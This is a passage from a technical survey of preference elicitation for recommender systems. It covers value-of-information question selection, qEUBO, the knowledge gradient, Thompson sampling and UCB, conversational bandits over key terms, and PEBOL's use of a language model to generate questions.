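Doing this for every pair is slow. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, and choosing one question took 10.4 seconds. Guo and Sanner tested a restricted version that considers only the 19 pairs that include the current best item, which took 1.0 second. It performed almost as well, because after the second question the full search always chose a pair of this kind.

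Both figures come to about 55 milliseconds per pair. At that speed, choosing each question from a list of 506 houses, the largest Guo and Sanner tested, would take about two hours with all pairs and 28 seconds with the restricted version. Even the restricted version would miss their target of a few seconds on a computer of that time. Their simplest rule, which is nearly the same as Brochu's, pairs the best item with the rival that has the highest expected improvement. It took 2 milliseconds with 20 items.

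Guo and Sanner tested the rules on 20 artificial items, 120 personal computers and the 506 houses, with 20 runs of up to 20 questions. They compared the value-of-information rules with rules that chose a random pair, the two items with the highest expected utility, or the best item and the most uncertain one. The simulated users answered according to a different model from the one the system assumed, so the experiment also tested whether the method works when its assumption is wrong. The value-of-information rules did best throughout. The restricted version was among the best on every dataset, and its loss fell with each additional question. Guo and Sanner did not test Thompson sampling.

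### The best pair to recommend is the best pair to ask about

Choosing a question by EVOI requires a nested search, because the system has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer to every candidate question. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows how to avoid this for comparison questions. If the system recommends a pair of items {x, y} and the user takes the better one, the pair's expected utility is E[max(u(x), u(y))]. When the user always names the item they truly prefer, the pair that maximizes this value is also the comparison question with the highest EVOI.

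The argument has two steps:

1. After hearing which item the user prefers, the system can always recommend that item. So the expected utility of the recommendation after the question is at least the value of the pair as a recommendation.
2. For any question, take the item the system would recommend after each of the two answers, and put these two items into a new pair. A user who chooses freely from the new pair does at least as well as one who has to take the item the system assigns. So the new pair is worth at least as much as a recommendation as the original pair was as a question.

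Together, these steps show that the best pair to recommend is also an optimal pair to ask about, with the same value for both purposes. For A and B, E[max(u(A), u(B))] is 0.818. Subtracting A's expected utility of 0.75 gives an EVOI of 0.068, with no need to work out what the system would recommend after each answer.

Step 2 also gives a fast algorithm, query iteration. The system starts with any pair, replaces each item with the best recommendation for the corresponding answer, and repeats until the pair stops changing. Depending on the starting pair, it may stop at a pair that isn't the best. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports computing times for a dataset with 506 options. An exact search took two weeks for the highest EVOI and two days for the best set to recommend. Building the set greedily, one item at a time, took 0.93 seconds, and query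 iteration took 0.05 seconds.

The claim in the 2011 article's subtitle, "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!", holds only for the next question, so it has the same weakness as one-step EVOI. It also holds only for questions that ask the user to choose from a set, not for yes-or-no questions about a single item. Within those limits the result is useful, because a system that always shows the best pair can let the user stop at any time and take one of the two items.

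### Very large catalogues

An exact search needs roughly n³ item evaluations for n items. There are about n²/2 pairs, and for each pair the system has to search all n items for the best recommendation after each of the two possible answers. With 100 restaurants, that is 4,950 × 2 × 100, or nearly a million evaluations. Two Thompson draws each need one pass over the list, or 200 evaluations in total. An exhaustive search by Vendrov and colleagues on 1,682 films took more than a day.

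Their own method searches without listing the items. It represents each film by a vector of learned features and lets the items in a question be any vectors, including ones that match no real film. EVOI changes smoothly as these vectors change, so the system can use gradient ascent, which repeatedly shifts each vector slightly in the direction that increases EVOI.

The search ends with two imaginary films, which the system has to replace with real ones. For each answer the user could give when comparing the imaginary films, the system finds the real film it would then recommend, and it asks the user to compare those two real films. This is one step of query iteration, so the real pair is at least as valuable as the imaginary one if the user answers without error. Choosing the real films nearest to the imaginary ones might produce two that differ only in some unimportant way.

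The gradient method saves time only on very large lists. With a million books, and 500 sampled users to represent the belief, its fastest version chose a pair in 0.94 seconds, compared with 4.26 seconds for the greedy method. For sets of five books, the times were 1.0 and 17.6 seconds. But on the 1,682 films, the greedy method took 0.01 seconds and the fastest gradient version took 0.88.

### Inconsistent answers: qEUBO and the knowledge gradient

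Viappiani and Boutilier also showed that the best pair to recommend is close to the best question when users make errors. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an acquisition rule for preferential Bayesian optimization, named for the expected utility of the best option among q items. For pairs, the rule selects the x and y with the highest E[max(u(x), u(y))], which has a simple formula when the belief about u is Gaussian.

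qEUBO does not favor pairs of near-duplicates, which two independent Thompson draws can produce. In the example with 20 nearly identical pizzerias at an expected utility of 0.5 and one Ethiopian restaurant at 0.6, the expected utility of the better option is about 0.50 for two pizzerias and 0.64 for the Ethiopian restaurant and a pizzeria. qEUBO therefore always compares the two kinds of food, while two Thompson draws do so 43% of the time.

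Astudillo and colleagues prove that if the user answers according to the logistic form with noise s, the expected utility after qEUBO's question is at most 0.28 × s below what the best question would achieve with a user who makes no errors. For s = 0.1, the bound is 0.028, which is small in absolute terms but about 40% of the EVOI of comparing A with B.

They also explain why a popular form of expected improvement, which chooses both items together, can stall. Suppose the system has compared one good restaurant with many others and knows its utility precisely. That restaurant can't improve on the current best, so the rule leaves it out of the next question and compares the other restaurants with each other. The system never learns whether any of them beats the good one. Astudillo and colleagues prove that the regret can stay above a fixed amount forever in such a case. By contrast, under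 certain technical conditions, the simple regret of qEUBO shrinks faster than 1/n after n questions. Brochu's rule avoids this problem because it always includes the current best item.

The knowledge gradient is the name for one-step EVOI in Bayesian optimization. Computing it for comparisons seemed to require an approximation because, after an answer, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for Gaussian beliefs and probit answers. If the user prefers x to y, the new expected utility of any item z is

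μ(z) + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov(u(z), u(x) − u(y)) / √(V + 1).

V is the variance of the gap u(x) − u(y), the 1 is the noise variance of the comparison, and τ is the expected gap divided by √(V + 1). φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is the same function as in the probit form.

The ratio φ(τ) / Φ(τ) measures how surprising the answer is. If the system was sure that x would win, with τ = 2, and x does win, the ratio is 0.06 and the belief hardly changes. If y wins instead, the ratio is 2.37. Suppose the system's beliefs about the utilities of x and y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A win for x raises its expected utility by 0.46 and lowers y's by the same amount. If a third item's utility has a covariance of 0.8 with x's and 0 with y's, its expected utility rises by 0.37. To find the EVOI of a pair, the system calculates these new values for both answers, takes the highest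 after each, and averages the two, weighted by the probability of each answer.

Wu and Gardner compared the exact knowledge gradient with random pairs, a form of expected improvement, and the two-item version of qEUBO. They used six artificial functions with two to seven dimensions, and asked 100 questions after starting with four random pairs per dimension. With low noise, the knowledge gradient did best on all but one function. With high noise, it beat nearly all of the other methods. Expected improvement was competitive, although it was not designed for comparisons.

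The knowledge gradient, the exact method, can still do worse than qEUBO if its noise setting is wrong. On a two-dimensional function with error-free answers, qEUBO ended 0.0182 below the maximum and the knowledge gradient ended 0.0191 below it. The knowledge gradient assumed noisy answers, so it avoided comparing items close to each other, while qEUBO compared items near the estimated best.

### Searching over sequences of questions

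All of these rules look one question ahead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, returned to planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. The complete tree is too large to search. Ten items give 45 pairs with two possible answers each, so eight questions allow about 4 × 10¹⁵ different conversations.

Tree search spends its time on the promising parts. Each round has four steps:

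1. The system follows the current tree to a question that has looked good so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. It adds a new question there.
3. It simulates the rest of the conversation, drawing the user's answers from its belief.
4. It uses the result to update the score of every question on the path.

When time runs out, the system asks the opening question with the best average score, then starts a new search from the user's actual answer.

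This plan's reward for each question is the reduction in the variance of the belief, whereas Boutilier's plan aims for the best recommendation. These reductions add up to the starting variance minus the final variance, so the plan aims to end with the narrowest possible belief. This makes it a form of information gain with lookahead.

In tests with six to ten items and two to eight questions, the method left less uncertainty than six other rules on all three measures that Wang and colleagues used: the variance of the belief, the uncertainty about pairs and the uncertainty about rankings. Its lead grew with the number of questions in most settings, as one would expect from planning ahead. None of the measures is the regret of the final recommendation, so the results don't show that the user ends up with a better item. The six other rules included random choice, which did worst, but not Thompson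 sampling.

### Results against Thompson sampling

Vendrov and colleagues provide the most relevant direct comparison, although they don't call the competing rule Thompson sampling. Their baseline fills each place in the question by picking one sampled user at random and taking that user's favourite item. For a pair, this is in effect two independent Thompson draws. The simulated users answered according to the logistic form. The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to reduce average regret to a set level.

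| Method | 5,000 artificial items, regret from 10.45 to 1.0 | 1,682 films, regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Thompson draws | 7 | 5 |
| Gradient search for EVOI | 5 | 6 |
| Query iteration | 7 | 6 |
| Greedy search for the best pair | 7 | 6 |

Gradient search won by two questions on the artificial items, and Thompson sampling won by one on the films. The differences are small, and the artificial test had only 20 runs, compared with 100 for the films. The film test is closer to a real interview because it uses ten questions and tastes learned from real ratings.

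The film test also included the exhaustive search, which should be the best possible one-step method. It lowered regret the most over the first two questions, then fell behind and needed six questions to reach a regret of 0.03. Vendrov and colleagues attribute this to the method looking only one step ahead. A search limited to the five films with the highest expected utility needed nine questions.

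On 200,000 books, the gradient search did worse than the other methods when it started from pairs chosen to split the sampled users evenly. It caught up when it started from the pairs drawn by Thompson sampling, a much simpler random rule that takes little compute.

EVOI-type rules do better in longer searches. Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on three artificial functions and three problems based on real data: choosing among 100 kinds of sushi, designing a car cab, and adjusting an animation to look like fire. Each run began with 16 to 28 random comparisons and continued with 150 more, and they averaged results over 50 or 100 runs per problem. They compared qEUBO with two independent Thompson draws, two forms of expected improvement, random pairs, and a rule that maximises information gain about which item is best. When each question offered two items, qEUBO had the lowest simple regret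 on every problem except the car cab. Expected improvement came second overall and Thompson sampling third.

The information-gain rule did clearly worse than qEUBO, even though it counts only information about the best item, which should answer the main objection to information gain. Astudillo and colleagues point out that the rule depends on an integral that is hard to approximate, so the poor result may come from the approximation. The rule was also the slowest, at 13 to 25 seconds per question, compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO and 6 to 10 for Thompson sampling.

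When each question offered four items instead of two, qEUBO had the lowest regret on all six problems and reached a given regret in fewer questions. Similarly, in the film test, the best methods, including Thompson sampling, needed three or four questions instead of five or six when each question offered five films. Users have to read more options per question, however, and neither experiment measured that effort.

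qEUBO's advantage was less consistent in the 30-question test by Xu and colleagues. The evidence that the exact knowledge gradient is better than Thompson sampling is only indirect, because Wu and Gardner left Thompson sampling out of their comparison. They found that the exact knowledge gradient beat qEUBO on most of their functions.

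## Questions about attributes and key phrases

People can only rate or compare films they know something about. Nobody knows most of the films on a list of 38,000, but almost anyone can say whether they feel like "a quirky comedy" tonight. One answer about a phrase also gives the system information about every film the phrase describes. Because the system asks about phrases but recommends films, it needs a way to turn each answer into a belief about films.

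### One space for phrases and items

Yang, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Keyphrase-Item Coembeddings for Interactive Recommendation*, do this in four steps:

1. They start from a table of which users chose which items. A matrix factorisation turns it into one vector per user and one per item, so that the product of the two is high where the user chose the item.
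2. A second table counts how often each user wrote each key phrase in tags or reviews. A linear regression, with the user vectors fixed, gives each phrase a vector that predicts these counts in the same way.
3. For a new session, the system holds a Gaussian belief about the user's vector, centred on zero. If the user has a history, the system updates the belief on it before asking anything.
4. The system asks about a phrase, records a yes as 5 and a no as 0, updates the belief and ranks the items again.

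The model uses the same user vector for phrases and items, so an answer about one changes the expected utility of the other. The regression assumes that people write about what they like, so someone who often complains about "quirky" films in reviews would mislead it. The phrase vectors seem to capture meaning, since the nearest neighbours of "conspiracy" on the film site MovieLens were "thriller", "assassination", "cia", "assassin" and "spying".

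The system uses the linear Gaussian update, with the phrase's vector k in place of the item's vector and the answer (5 for yes, 0 for no) in place of the rating. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the prior has mean (0, 0) and variances of 1, and the noise variance is 1. The phrase "quirky comedy" is at (1, 0). A yes moves the mean to (2.5, 0), which raises the expected utility of a film at (0.8, 0.6) from 0 to 2. A no leaves the mean at (0, 0), because the system had predicted a strength of 0 and recorded a 0, so the ranking of films doesn't change if a new user's first answer is no. If the mean had started at (2, 0), a yes would have moved it to (3.5, 0) and a no would have moved it to (1, 0).

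This treatment of "no" makes some sense because most phrases don't apply to a given film, so "no" is the usual answer and carries little information.

### Scoring a phrase

The rules from earlier sections carry over, with phrases as the things to score. As before, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the belief:

- The greedy rule asks about the phrase with the highest predicted strength, k·μ.
- The maximum-variance rule asks about the phrase with the highest kᵀΣk.
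- UCB adds a weighted uncertainty bonus to the predicted strength. The printed formula uses the variance for this bonus, where the standard Gaussian process version uses the standard deviation.
- Thompson sampling makes a separate draw for each phrase from its predicted distribution, and asks about the phrase with the highest draw.

As with ratings, the new covariance doesn't depend on the answer, and the maximum-variance rule uses only the covariance. Two users who start with the same covariance therefore get the same questions in the same order, whatever they answer. The system could choose all the questions before the conversation starts.

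All users without a history would get the same list of questions. It would begin with the phrase that has the longest vector, which is probably a very common one, because the regression has to reproduce larger counts for common phrases. Users with different histories get different lists, but their answers still don't affect the questions, because a yes or no is treated as a measurement with Gaussian noise. Under a probit model, a surprising answer changes the covariance differently from an expected one, so users who answer differently can get different questions.

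### Ten questions about films, artists and restaurants

Yang and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets. MovieLens had 38,378 films and 4,004 key phrases, the music site LastFM had 11,424 artists and 1,153 phrases, and Yelp had 7,356 Toronto businesses and 234 phrases. Each simulated session had one target item from the user's held-out choices. The simulated user said yes to any phrase attached to the target and no to all others. The system started from the user's history, asked ten questions, and was scored by hit ratio at ten.

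UCB was the most stable rule and generally matched or beat the others on all three collections. The greedy rule did moderately well on MovieLens and LastFM, but no better than random questions on Yelp. Maximum variance did well on Yelp. Yelp ratings are mostly high, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this made the predicted strengths uninformative, leaving only the variance to guide the questions. Thompson sampling did about as well as random questions.

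Even with the best rule, the target film reached the top ten in fewer than one session in five, though a random list of ten would contain it only about once in 3,800 sessions.

Part of UCB's stability may come from tuning. The weight on its bonus was 1 on MovieLens and LastFM but 5 on Yelp, where maximum variance worked well, so UCB was set to resemble maximum variance on that dataset. Thompson sampling had no such setting. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor result to the high uncertainty that remains after only a few answers, which makes the draws vary widely.

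Two details of the method probably made this worse, although the experiment didn't test either. The first is that the method draws each phrase's strength separately. The highest of 4,004 independent draws from the same normal distribution is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. If one phrase had an expected strength two standard deviations above all the others, it would still have the highest draw only about 6% of the time. Drawing one whole user vector would give near-duplicates such as LastFM's "j-pop" and "jpop" similar strengths, but it might not fix the problem on MovieLens, where the vectors have 200 dimensions and many phrases may be nearly unrelated.

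The second is that the predicted distribution includes the noise in the answer as well as the uncertainty about the user. Standard Thompson sampling would leave this noise out. With the settings for LastFM and Yelp, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, twice the value of a yes, and it doesn't shrink as the system learns. It does no harm to UCB because it raises every phrase's score by the same amount.

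The user's history also mattered. Using UCB, Yang and colleagues compared starting from the user's own history, from zero, and from the average user. Starting from the user's own history was best at every step, but on MovieLens the other two had almost caught up after ten questions. A gap remained on LastFM and a small one on Yelp. Consistent with this, the best weight for an answer was highest on MovieLens, where the system did best when it gave an answer about a phrase 1,000 times the precision (one over the noise variance) of a past choice. On LastFM and Yelp, it did best when it gave both the same precision.

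The experiment has no comparison with questions about items, because the simulated user has never seen the target.

### Asking on a schedule

A recommender that people use over months can also learn from how they respond to its recommendations, and it has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. *Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes ConUCB, a system that recommends one item per round and occasionally asks a question about a key term, such as "Are you interested in news about basketball?"

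ConUCB asks questions on a schedule fixed in advance. In the main experiments, the total number of questions by round t is 5⌊log t⌋. With natural logarithms, this means five questions at each of rounds 3, 8, 21, 55, 149 and 404, or 30 questions in the first 1,000 rounds. Asking five questions every 50 rounds led to much larger regret, even though it amounts to 100 questions over the same period. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the logarithmic schedule having more questions at the beginning, when the system has the least information.

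ConUCB represents a key term as a weighted average of the vectors of its items. It picks the term whose answer should most reduce the error in the predicted utilities of the items on offer that round, rather than using UCB or Thompson sampling. It then estimates the user's tastes in two stages, first from the answers about terms and then from the clicks, with the second estimate pulled towards the first. It uses UCB to choose the item to recommend.

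In simulations with 5,000 items and 500 key terms, all the methods that asked about key terms, even one that picked them at random, had much lower regret than one that asked about extra items. ConUCB had the lowest. The results were similar on Yelp. On data from the Chinese news platform Toutiao, ConUCB again did best, but picking terms at random beat two rules based on reducing uncertainty, because those rules kept returning to terms that covered large groups of articles. In all these tests, a formula generated the answers about key terms by averaging the user's utilities for the related items. ConUCB assumes this relation, so real answers would probably help it less.

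### Improving on ConUCB

ConUCB's two-stage estimate wastes information, because it estimates the same tastes twice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits*, pool clicks and answers in a single regression, a framework they call ConLinUCB. They tried three ways of choosing the key term:

| Rule for choosing the key term | Regret reduction against ConUCB, simulated data |
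|---|---|
| UCB | 35% |
| Random choice from a small set of terms that covers every direction | 37% |
| Maximum variance | 43% |

The plain UCB rule already achieved most of the gain, which suggests that the gain came from the pooled estimate. On LastFM and MovieLens, the other two rules had smaller gains, between 13% and 17%. Total computing time for 5,000 rounds on MovieLens fell from 11,297 seconds to 4,821 with maximum variance and 3,127 with the precomputed set.

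Maximum variance beat UCB here, whereas UCB was more reliable in the ten-question test, probably because ConLinUCB also learns from its recommendations. It uses UCB to recommend an item every round, which already concentrates the recommendations on what the user seems to like, so its questions can be used just to explore. In the ten-question test, the questions were the only source of new information, so they had to serve both purposes. The maximum-variance rule also doesn't produce a fixed questionnaire in ConLinUCB, because the covariance depends on the recommended items, which depend on earlier answers.

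A fixed schedule interrupts users whose tastes are already well estimated, and asks nothing when the estimates are uncertain. *Leveraging the Power of Conversations* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a method called CLiME, which checks whether it has enough information in each direction of the space of tastes. Where it has too little, it asks about the key term closest to that direction. The amount of information required rises over the rounds. A companion method, CLiSK, keeps the schedule but adds random noise to the key terms' vectors before choosing greedily, which serves a similar purpose to Thompson sampling. Over 6,000 rounds on four datasets, regret was at least 14.6% lower than with the best earlier method.

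Liu and colleagues also revise the theory. Zhang and colleagues had proved a smaller regret bound for ConUCB than for LinUCB, the standard method that asks no questions, but the improvement affects only part of the bound. With d features, both bounds grow like d√T log T. An apparently better bound in the 2023 paper relied on treating as constant a quantity that shrinks as d grows. CLiSK and CLiME have bounds that grow like √(dT log T), close to the lowest rate any method can achieve.

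### One pool for questions and recommendations

In a short conversation, each turn is either a question or a recommendation. Li, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items*, let one Thompson draw make that choice. Their system, ConTS, puts items and attributes in the same pool, with vectors learned from existing users:

1. The belief about a new user starts at the average of the existing users' vectors.
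2. The system draws one whole user vector and scores every item and attribute against it. Each attribute that the user has already accepted adds a bonus to similar items and attributes.
3. If an attribute has the highest score, the system asks about it. If an item does, the system recommends the ten best items.
4. A yes to an attribute removes every item without it. A rejected attribute or item leaves the pool. The system then updates the belief and makes a new draw.

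The conversation ends when the user accepts a recommendation or after 15 turns. The simulated user wants one particular item and says yes only to its attributes. The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded.

| Method | Yelp | LastFM | Kuaishou (short videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConUCB | 26% | 15% | 15% |
| EAR, a policy learned from existing users | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| ConTS without sampling | 49% | 6% | 14% |
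| ConTS without the bonus for accepted attributes | 33% | 15% | 40% |
| ConTS with UCB in place of sampling | 74% | 16% | 41% |
| ConTS | 76% | 16% | 49% |

On Yelp, ConTS also needed fewer turns, 8.6 on average against 13.0 for ConUCB. The Yelp results are high partly because each question there covers a group of related attributes, more than 20 on average, and the user picks from the list.

Thompson sampling beat UCB slightly on Yelp and LastFM and clearly on Kuaishou, the reverse of the ranking in the key-phrase test. ConTS draws one vector for the whole user, which avoids the inflation from thousands of separate draws. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of sampling, because the version without sampling also stopped updating the covariance matrix, which the system needs to calculate the mean correctly. The draws in ConTS were also narrow, with a starting standard deviation of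 0.01 per dimension, while a yes counted as a reward of 5. Some of the large gap between the two versions may therefore come from the missing update rather than from exploration.

ConUCB was also at a disadvantage because its original rule for key terms was too slow for Li and colleagues' collections, so they used a simpler one. Timing affected its success rate on Yelp, which ranged from 12% to 26% with different schedules, but the choice of attribute mattered more. With one schedule, replacing ConUCB's rule for choosing attributes with the ConTS score raised the success rate from 12% to 53%.

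ConTS scores an attribute by how much the user would like it, not by how much the answer would help. If nearly every restaurant on the list serves dinner, "dinner" may score highly, but a value-of-information rule would skip that question because a yes would rule out almost no restaurants.

Li and colleagues also print conversations in which ConTS loses. When one user wanted a video about Buddhism in China, ConTS and EAR started recommending too early, while ConUCB's schedule made it keep asking until it found the attribute "religion". EAR was faster than ConTS with a user whose taste was typical. It also overtook ConTS by a large margin once the system had enough records of the user's past behaviour, so the case for ConTS is limited to new or nearly new users.

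More recent work includes the form of the question in the same choice. *When and How to Ask* (2026) finds that the useful ways of asking change as a conversation moves from exploring to refining, and models the choice among them as a sequential decision problem.

### Comparing key terms

Yes-or-no questions about attributes have the same weakness as ratings, since people say yes to things they like to very different degrees. *Comparison-based Conversational Recommender System with Relative Bandit Feedback* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fan of the director Christopher Nolan who also enjoys Michael Bay's *Transformers* films. The fan says yes to both directors, so the system treats them as equally good. Asking "Nolan or Michael Bay?" shows which one the fan prefers.

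RelativeConUCB extends ConUCB to questions that ask which of two key terms the user prefers. It can record the answer in three ways: count the preferred term as a yes and ignore the other, count the preferred term as a yes and the other as a no, or treat the difference between the two terms' vectors as a single observation. The third option shows the direction of the user's preferences but not their scale, because doubling every utility would leave the expected answers unchanged. Clicks on recommended items supply the scale.

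RelativeConUCB was published without a regret guarantee. Zou, Zeng and Zuo (2026), in *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback*, prove one for the same combination of clicks on items and comparisons of key terms. Their method, HyConUCB, recommends items by UCB and draws pairs of terms at random, with probabilities that favour uncertain pairs but still cover every direction in the space of user preferences. In their bound, the comparisons reduce regret by a constant factor that improves when the system asks more often, but they don't change how regret grows with the number of rounds.

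### Soft attributes

*On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) defines a soft attribute as a property that people can't verify or universally agree on, but for which it makes sense to say that one item has more of it than another. Being thought-provoking is a soft attribute of a film, unlike its director, which is a matter of record. A yes or no answer suits soft attributes poorly because it depends on how much of the attribute the person has in mind.

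Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, ask relative questions instead. The system shows a few films and asks whether the user would prefer something more or less thought-provoking. To interpret the answer, it uses a direction in the space of film vectors that corresponds to "thought-provoking". It finds this direction with a method from *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022). A classifier learns to separate films that people tagged "thought-provoking" from films that the same people tagged with other words. The direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and a film's position along it is the film's score.

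The answer model assumes that the user has an ideal film in mind and compares its score on the attribute with the average score of the films on screen. If the ideal film scores 0.8, the average is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the user says "more" with probability Φ(1), or 84%. The system approximates the posterior by sampling. In a combined question, the user first picks a favourite from the films shown and then says whether they would like more or less of the attribute than that film has.

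Some tags are rare, or people use them inconsistently, so the system may be unsure what a word means. Biyik and colleagues handle this by averaging the answer model over the plausible directions. If the gap between the ideal film and the films on screen is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.1, depending on the direction, the predicted probability of "more" is 63%. It would be 84% if the gap were known to be 0.5, so the uncertainty makes the answer count for less. They do not account for users who mean different things by the same word, which is a serious limit for words such as "exciting" and "boring", where people may disagree entirely.

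## PEBOL: using the two rules to steer a language model's questions

The systems in the previous section need a list of key phrases, a table of tags or earlier users' ratings before they can ask about an attribute. Austin and colleagues developed PEBOL, short for "Preference Elicitation with Bayesian Optimization augmented LLMs" (large language models), which needs only a written description of each item. An acquisition rule such as Thompson sampling or UCB chooses an item, and a language model writes a question based on it.

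### One turn of the conversation

PEBOL keeps a separate Beta belief about each item and starts them all at Beta(1, 1). Suppose the items are restaurants, and one of them is Le Pain Quotidien, whose description consists of its name and a few category labels such as "Bakeries", "Breakfast & Brunch" and "French". A turn runs as follows:

1. The acquisition rule picks one item. For UCB, PEBOL scores each item by a fixed percentile of its belief. Suppose the rule picks Le Pain Quotidien.
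2. GPT-3.5 reads that one description, together with the aspects it has already asked about. It names an important aspect of the item that isn't on the list, in at most three words. Here it names "bakery".
3. A second prompt turns the aspect into a yes-or-no question, "Do you like bakeries?"
4. The user answers yes or no. The system records the answer as a short phrase, which is "bakery" after a yes and "not bakery" after a no.
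5. A smaller language model scores how well each of the 100 descriptions fits the phrase, from 0 to 1.
6. The system updates its belief about every restaurant with that restaurant's score.

If the rule picks Le Pain Quotidien again on a later turn, GPT-3.5 has to choose a new aspect, such as "French pastries". The user never needs to know the restaurant, because its only role is to supply the topic of the question.

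Step 5 lets a single answer change all 100 beliefs, even though they are separate. It requires one run of the scoring model per item per question, or 1,000 runs for a ten-question conversation about 100 restaurants. Austin and colleagues list this computation as a limitation.

The rule chooses the item, and GPT-3.5 chooses the aspect to ask about. The prompt requests an important aspect, not one that splits the list evenly. PEBOL doesn't check how many of the 100 restaurants an aspect describes before asking about it, so "bakery" might describe 3 of them or 30.

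### Entailment as a source of ratings

The scores in step 5 come from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another, meaning that someone who accepts the first should also accept the second. For example, wanting to watch *Iron Man* entails wanting to watch a superhero film, but not the other way round. PEBOL checks whether an item's description entails the user's phrase. The description of *The Lion King* should entail "animated", but the description of *Titanic* should not.

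PEBOL keeps the aspects short because entailment usually goes from specific statements to general ones. A film description with twenty tags can easily entail "patriotism", but few descriptions would entail a long, detailed wish.

The scoring model has 400 million parameters and gives each pair of texts three raw scores, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. PEBOL drops the neutral score and calculates

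w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − c) / T)),

where e is the entailment score, c is the contradiction score and T is a setting called the temperature. If e exceeds c by 4, w is 0.98 at T = 1, 0.60 at T = 10 and 0.51 at T = 100. A high temperature therefore pushes all the scores towards one half. The order of the scores for a single answer stays the same, but the beliefs about different items end up almost identical, so Thompson sampling would choose between them almost at random.

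Dropping the neutral score can also make PEBOL treat a description that doesn't mention an aspect as a good match for it. Suppose a description doesn't mention outdoor seating, and the raw scores are 1 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 5 for neutral. With T = 1, the probability of entailment would be about 2% using all three scores, but w is 0.88 without the neutral score.

### Deriving the update

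The ordinary Beta update adds one to a for a yes or one to b for a no. PEBOL needs a version for scores between 0 and 1. In the model that Austin and colleagues use, each answer implies a hidden like or dislike of each item, and it is a like with probability u, the user's utility for the item. If the system knew that it was a like, the belief would go from Beta(a, b) to Beta(a + 1, b). If it knew that it was a dislike, the belief would go to Beta(a, b + 1). It knows only the score w, so it mixes the two:

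w × Beta(a + 1, b) + (1 − w) × Beta(a, b + 1).

A mixture of two Beta distributions is not itself a Beta distribution, so PEBOL replaces it with the nearest convenient one. The two parts have means (a + 1) / (a + b + 1) and a / (a + b + 1). The mean of the mixture is therefore

[w(a + 1) + (1 − w)a] / (a + b + 1) = (a + w) / (a + b + 1).

Beta(a + w, b + 1 − w) has exactly this mean, so the update adds w to a and 1 − w to b. When w is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary update.

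Suppose a restaurant fits the first answer well, with w = 0.9, and the second badly, with w = 0.2:

| Stage | Belief | Expected utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| After w = 0.9 | Beta(1.9, 1.1) | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| After w = 0.2 | Beta(2.1, 1.9) | 0.525 | 0.22 |

Matching the mean alone doesn't determine the new belief, because many Beta distributions share the same mean. Austin and colleagues choose the one in which a + b grows by one, and note that matching the variance as well would give a slightly different answer. After the first turn in the example, matching both would make a + b equal 2.54 instead of 3, so the belief would be wider.

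The mixture is also an approximation. Bayes' rule would weight its two parts by both w and how likely a like or a dislike was under the earlier belief. In the example, the exact rule gives an expected utility of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.26 after both turns. PEBOL's expected utility is close to this, but its standard deviation is too small.

Austin and colleagues approximate the belief because the number of parts in the mixture would otherwise double with every answer. But many of those parts are identical, since a like followed by a dislike leads to the same Beta distribution as a dislike followed by a like. After ten answers, each item has only 11 different parts, so a computer could easily store the exact belief.

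### Why UCB behaves like the greedy rule

PEBOL's way of fixing the total has a side effect on UCB. The argument below is an inference from the formulas; Austin and colleagues report only that UCB performed "quite similarly to greedy".

Each question adds w to every item's a and 1 − w to its b, so after t questions every item has the same total, a + b = t + 2. When two Beta beliefs have the same total, the one with the higher a has a higher mean and a higher value at every percentile. The item with the highest expected utility therefore also has the highest 95th percentile, so UCB and the greedy rule always pick the same item, apart from ties.

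In the earlier sections, UCB preferred restaurant B, with Beta(2, 1), to restaurant A, with Beta(9, 3), because the belief about B was based on one answer and the belief about A on ten. In PEBOL, the beliefs about all restaurants are based on the same number of answers, so UCB never has a less familiar restaurant to favour.

PEBOL's update treats conflicting evidence the same as no evidence. A restaurant with scores of 1 and 0 and one with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 both end at Beta(2, 2). If a score of 0.5 means that the answer had no bearing on the restaurant, the second belief should still be flat. Its 95th percentile would then be 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the first, and UCB would choose the second restaurant. An exact update, or one that matched the variance, would let UCB and the greedy rule choose differently.

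When the totals are equal, the maximum-variance rule picks the item whose expected utility is closest to one half. If every item is below one half, that is the item with the highest expected utility, so this rule also makes the same choice as the greedy rule.

Thompson sampling remains distinct because it is random. Suppose that after eight answers one restaurant has Beta(6, 4) and the other 99 have Beta(4, 6). The leader's expected utility is 0.6 and the others' is 0.4, but Thompson sampling picks the leader only about 15% of the time, because the highest of the other 99 draws usually exceeds the leader's.

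### Ten questions about 100 items

Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on three collections, taking 100 items at random from each. The Yelp restaurants all had at least 50 reviews and five category labels. The MovieLens films were among the 10% with the most ratings, and their descriptions gave the title, genres and 20 most common tags. Recipe-MPR has one-line descriptions of dishes, such as spaghetti with mushrooms, chicken and alfredo sauce.

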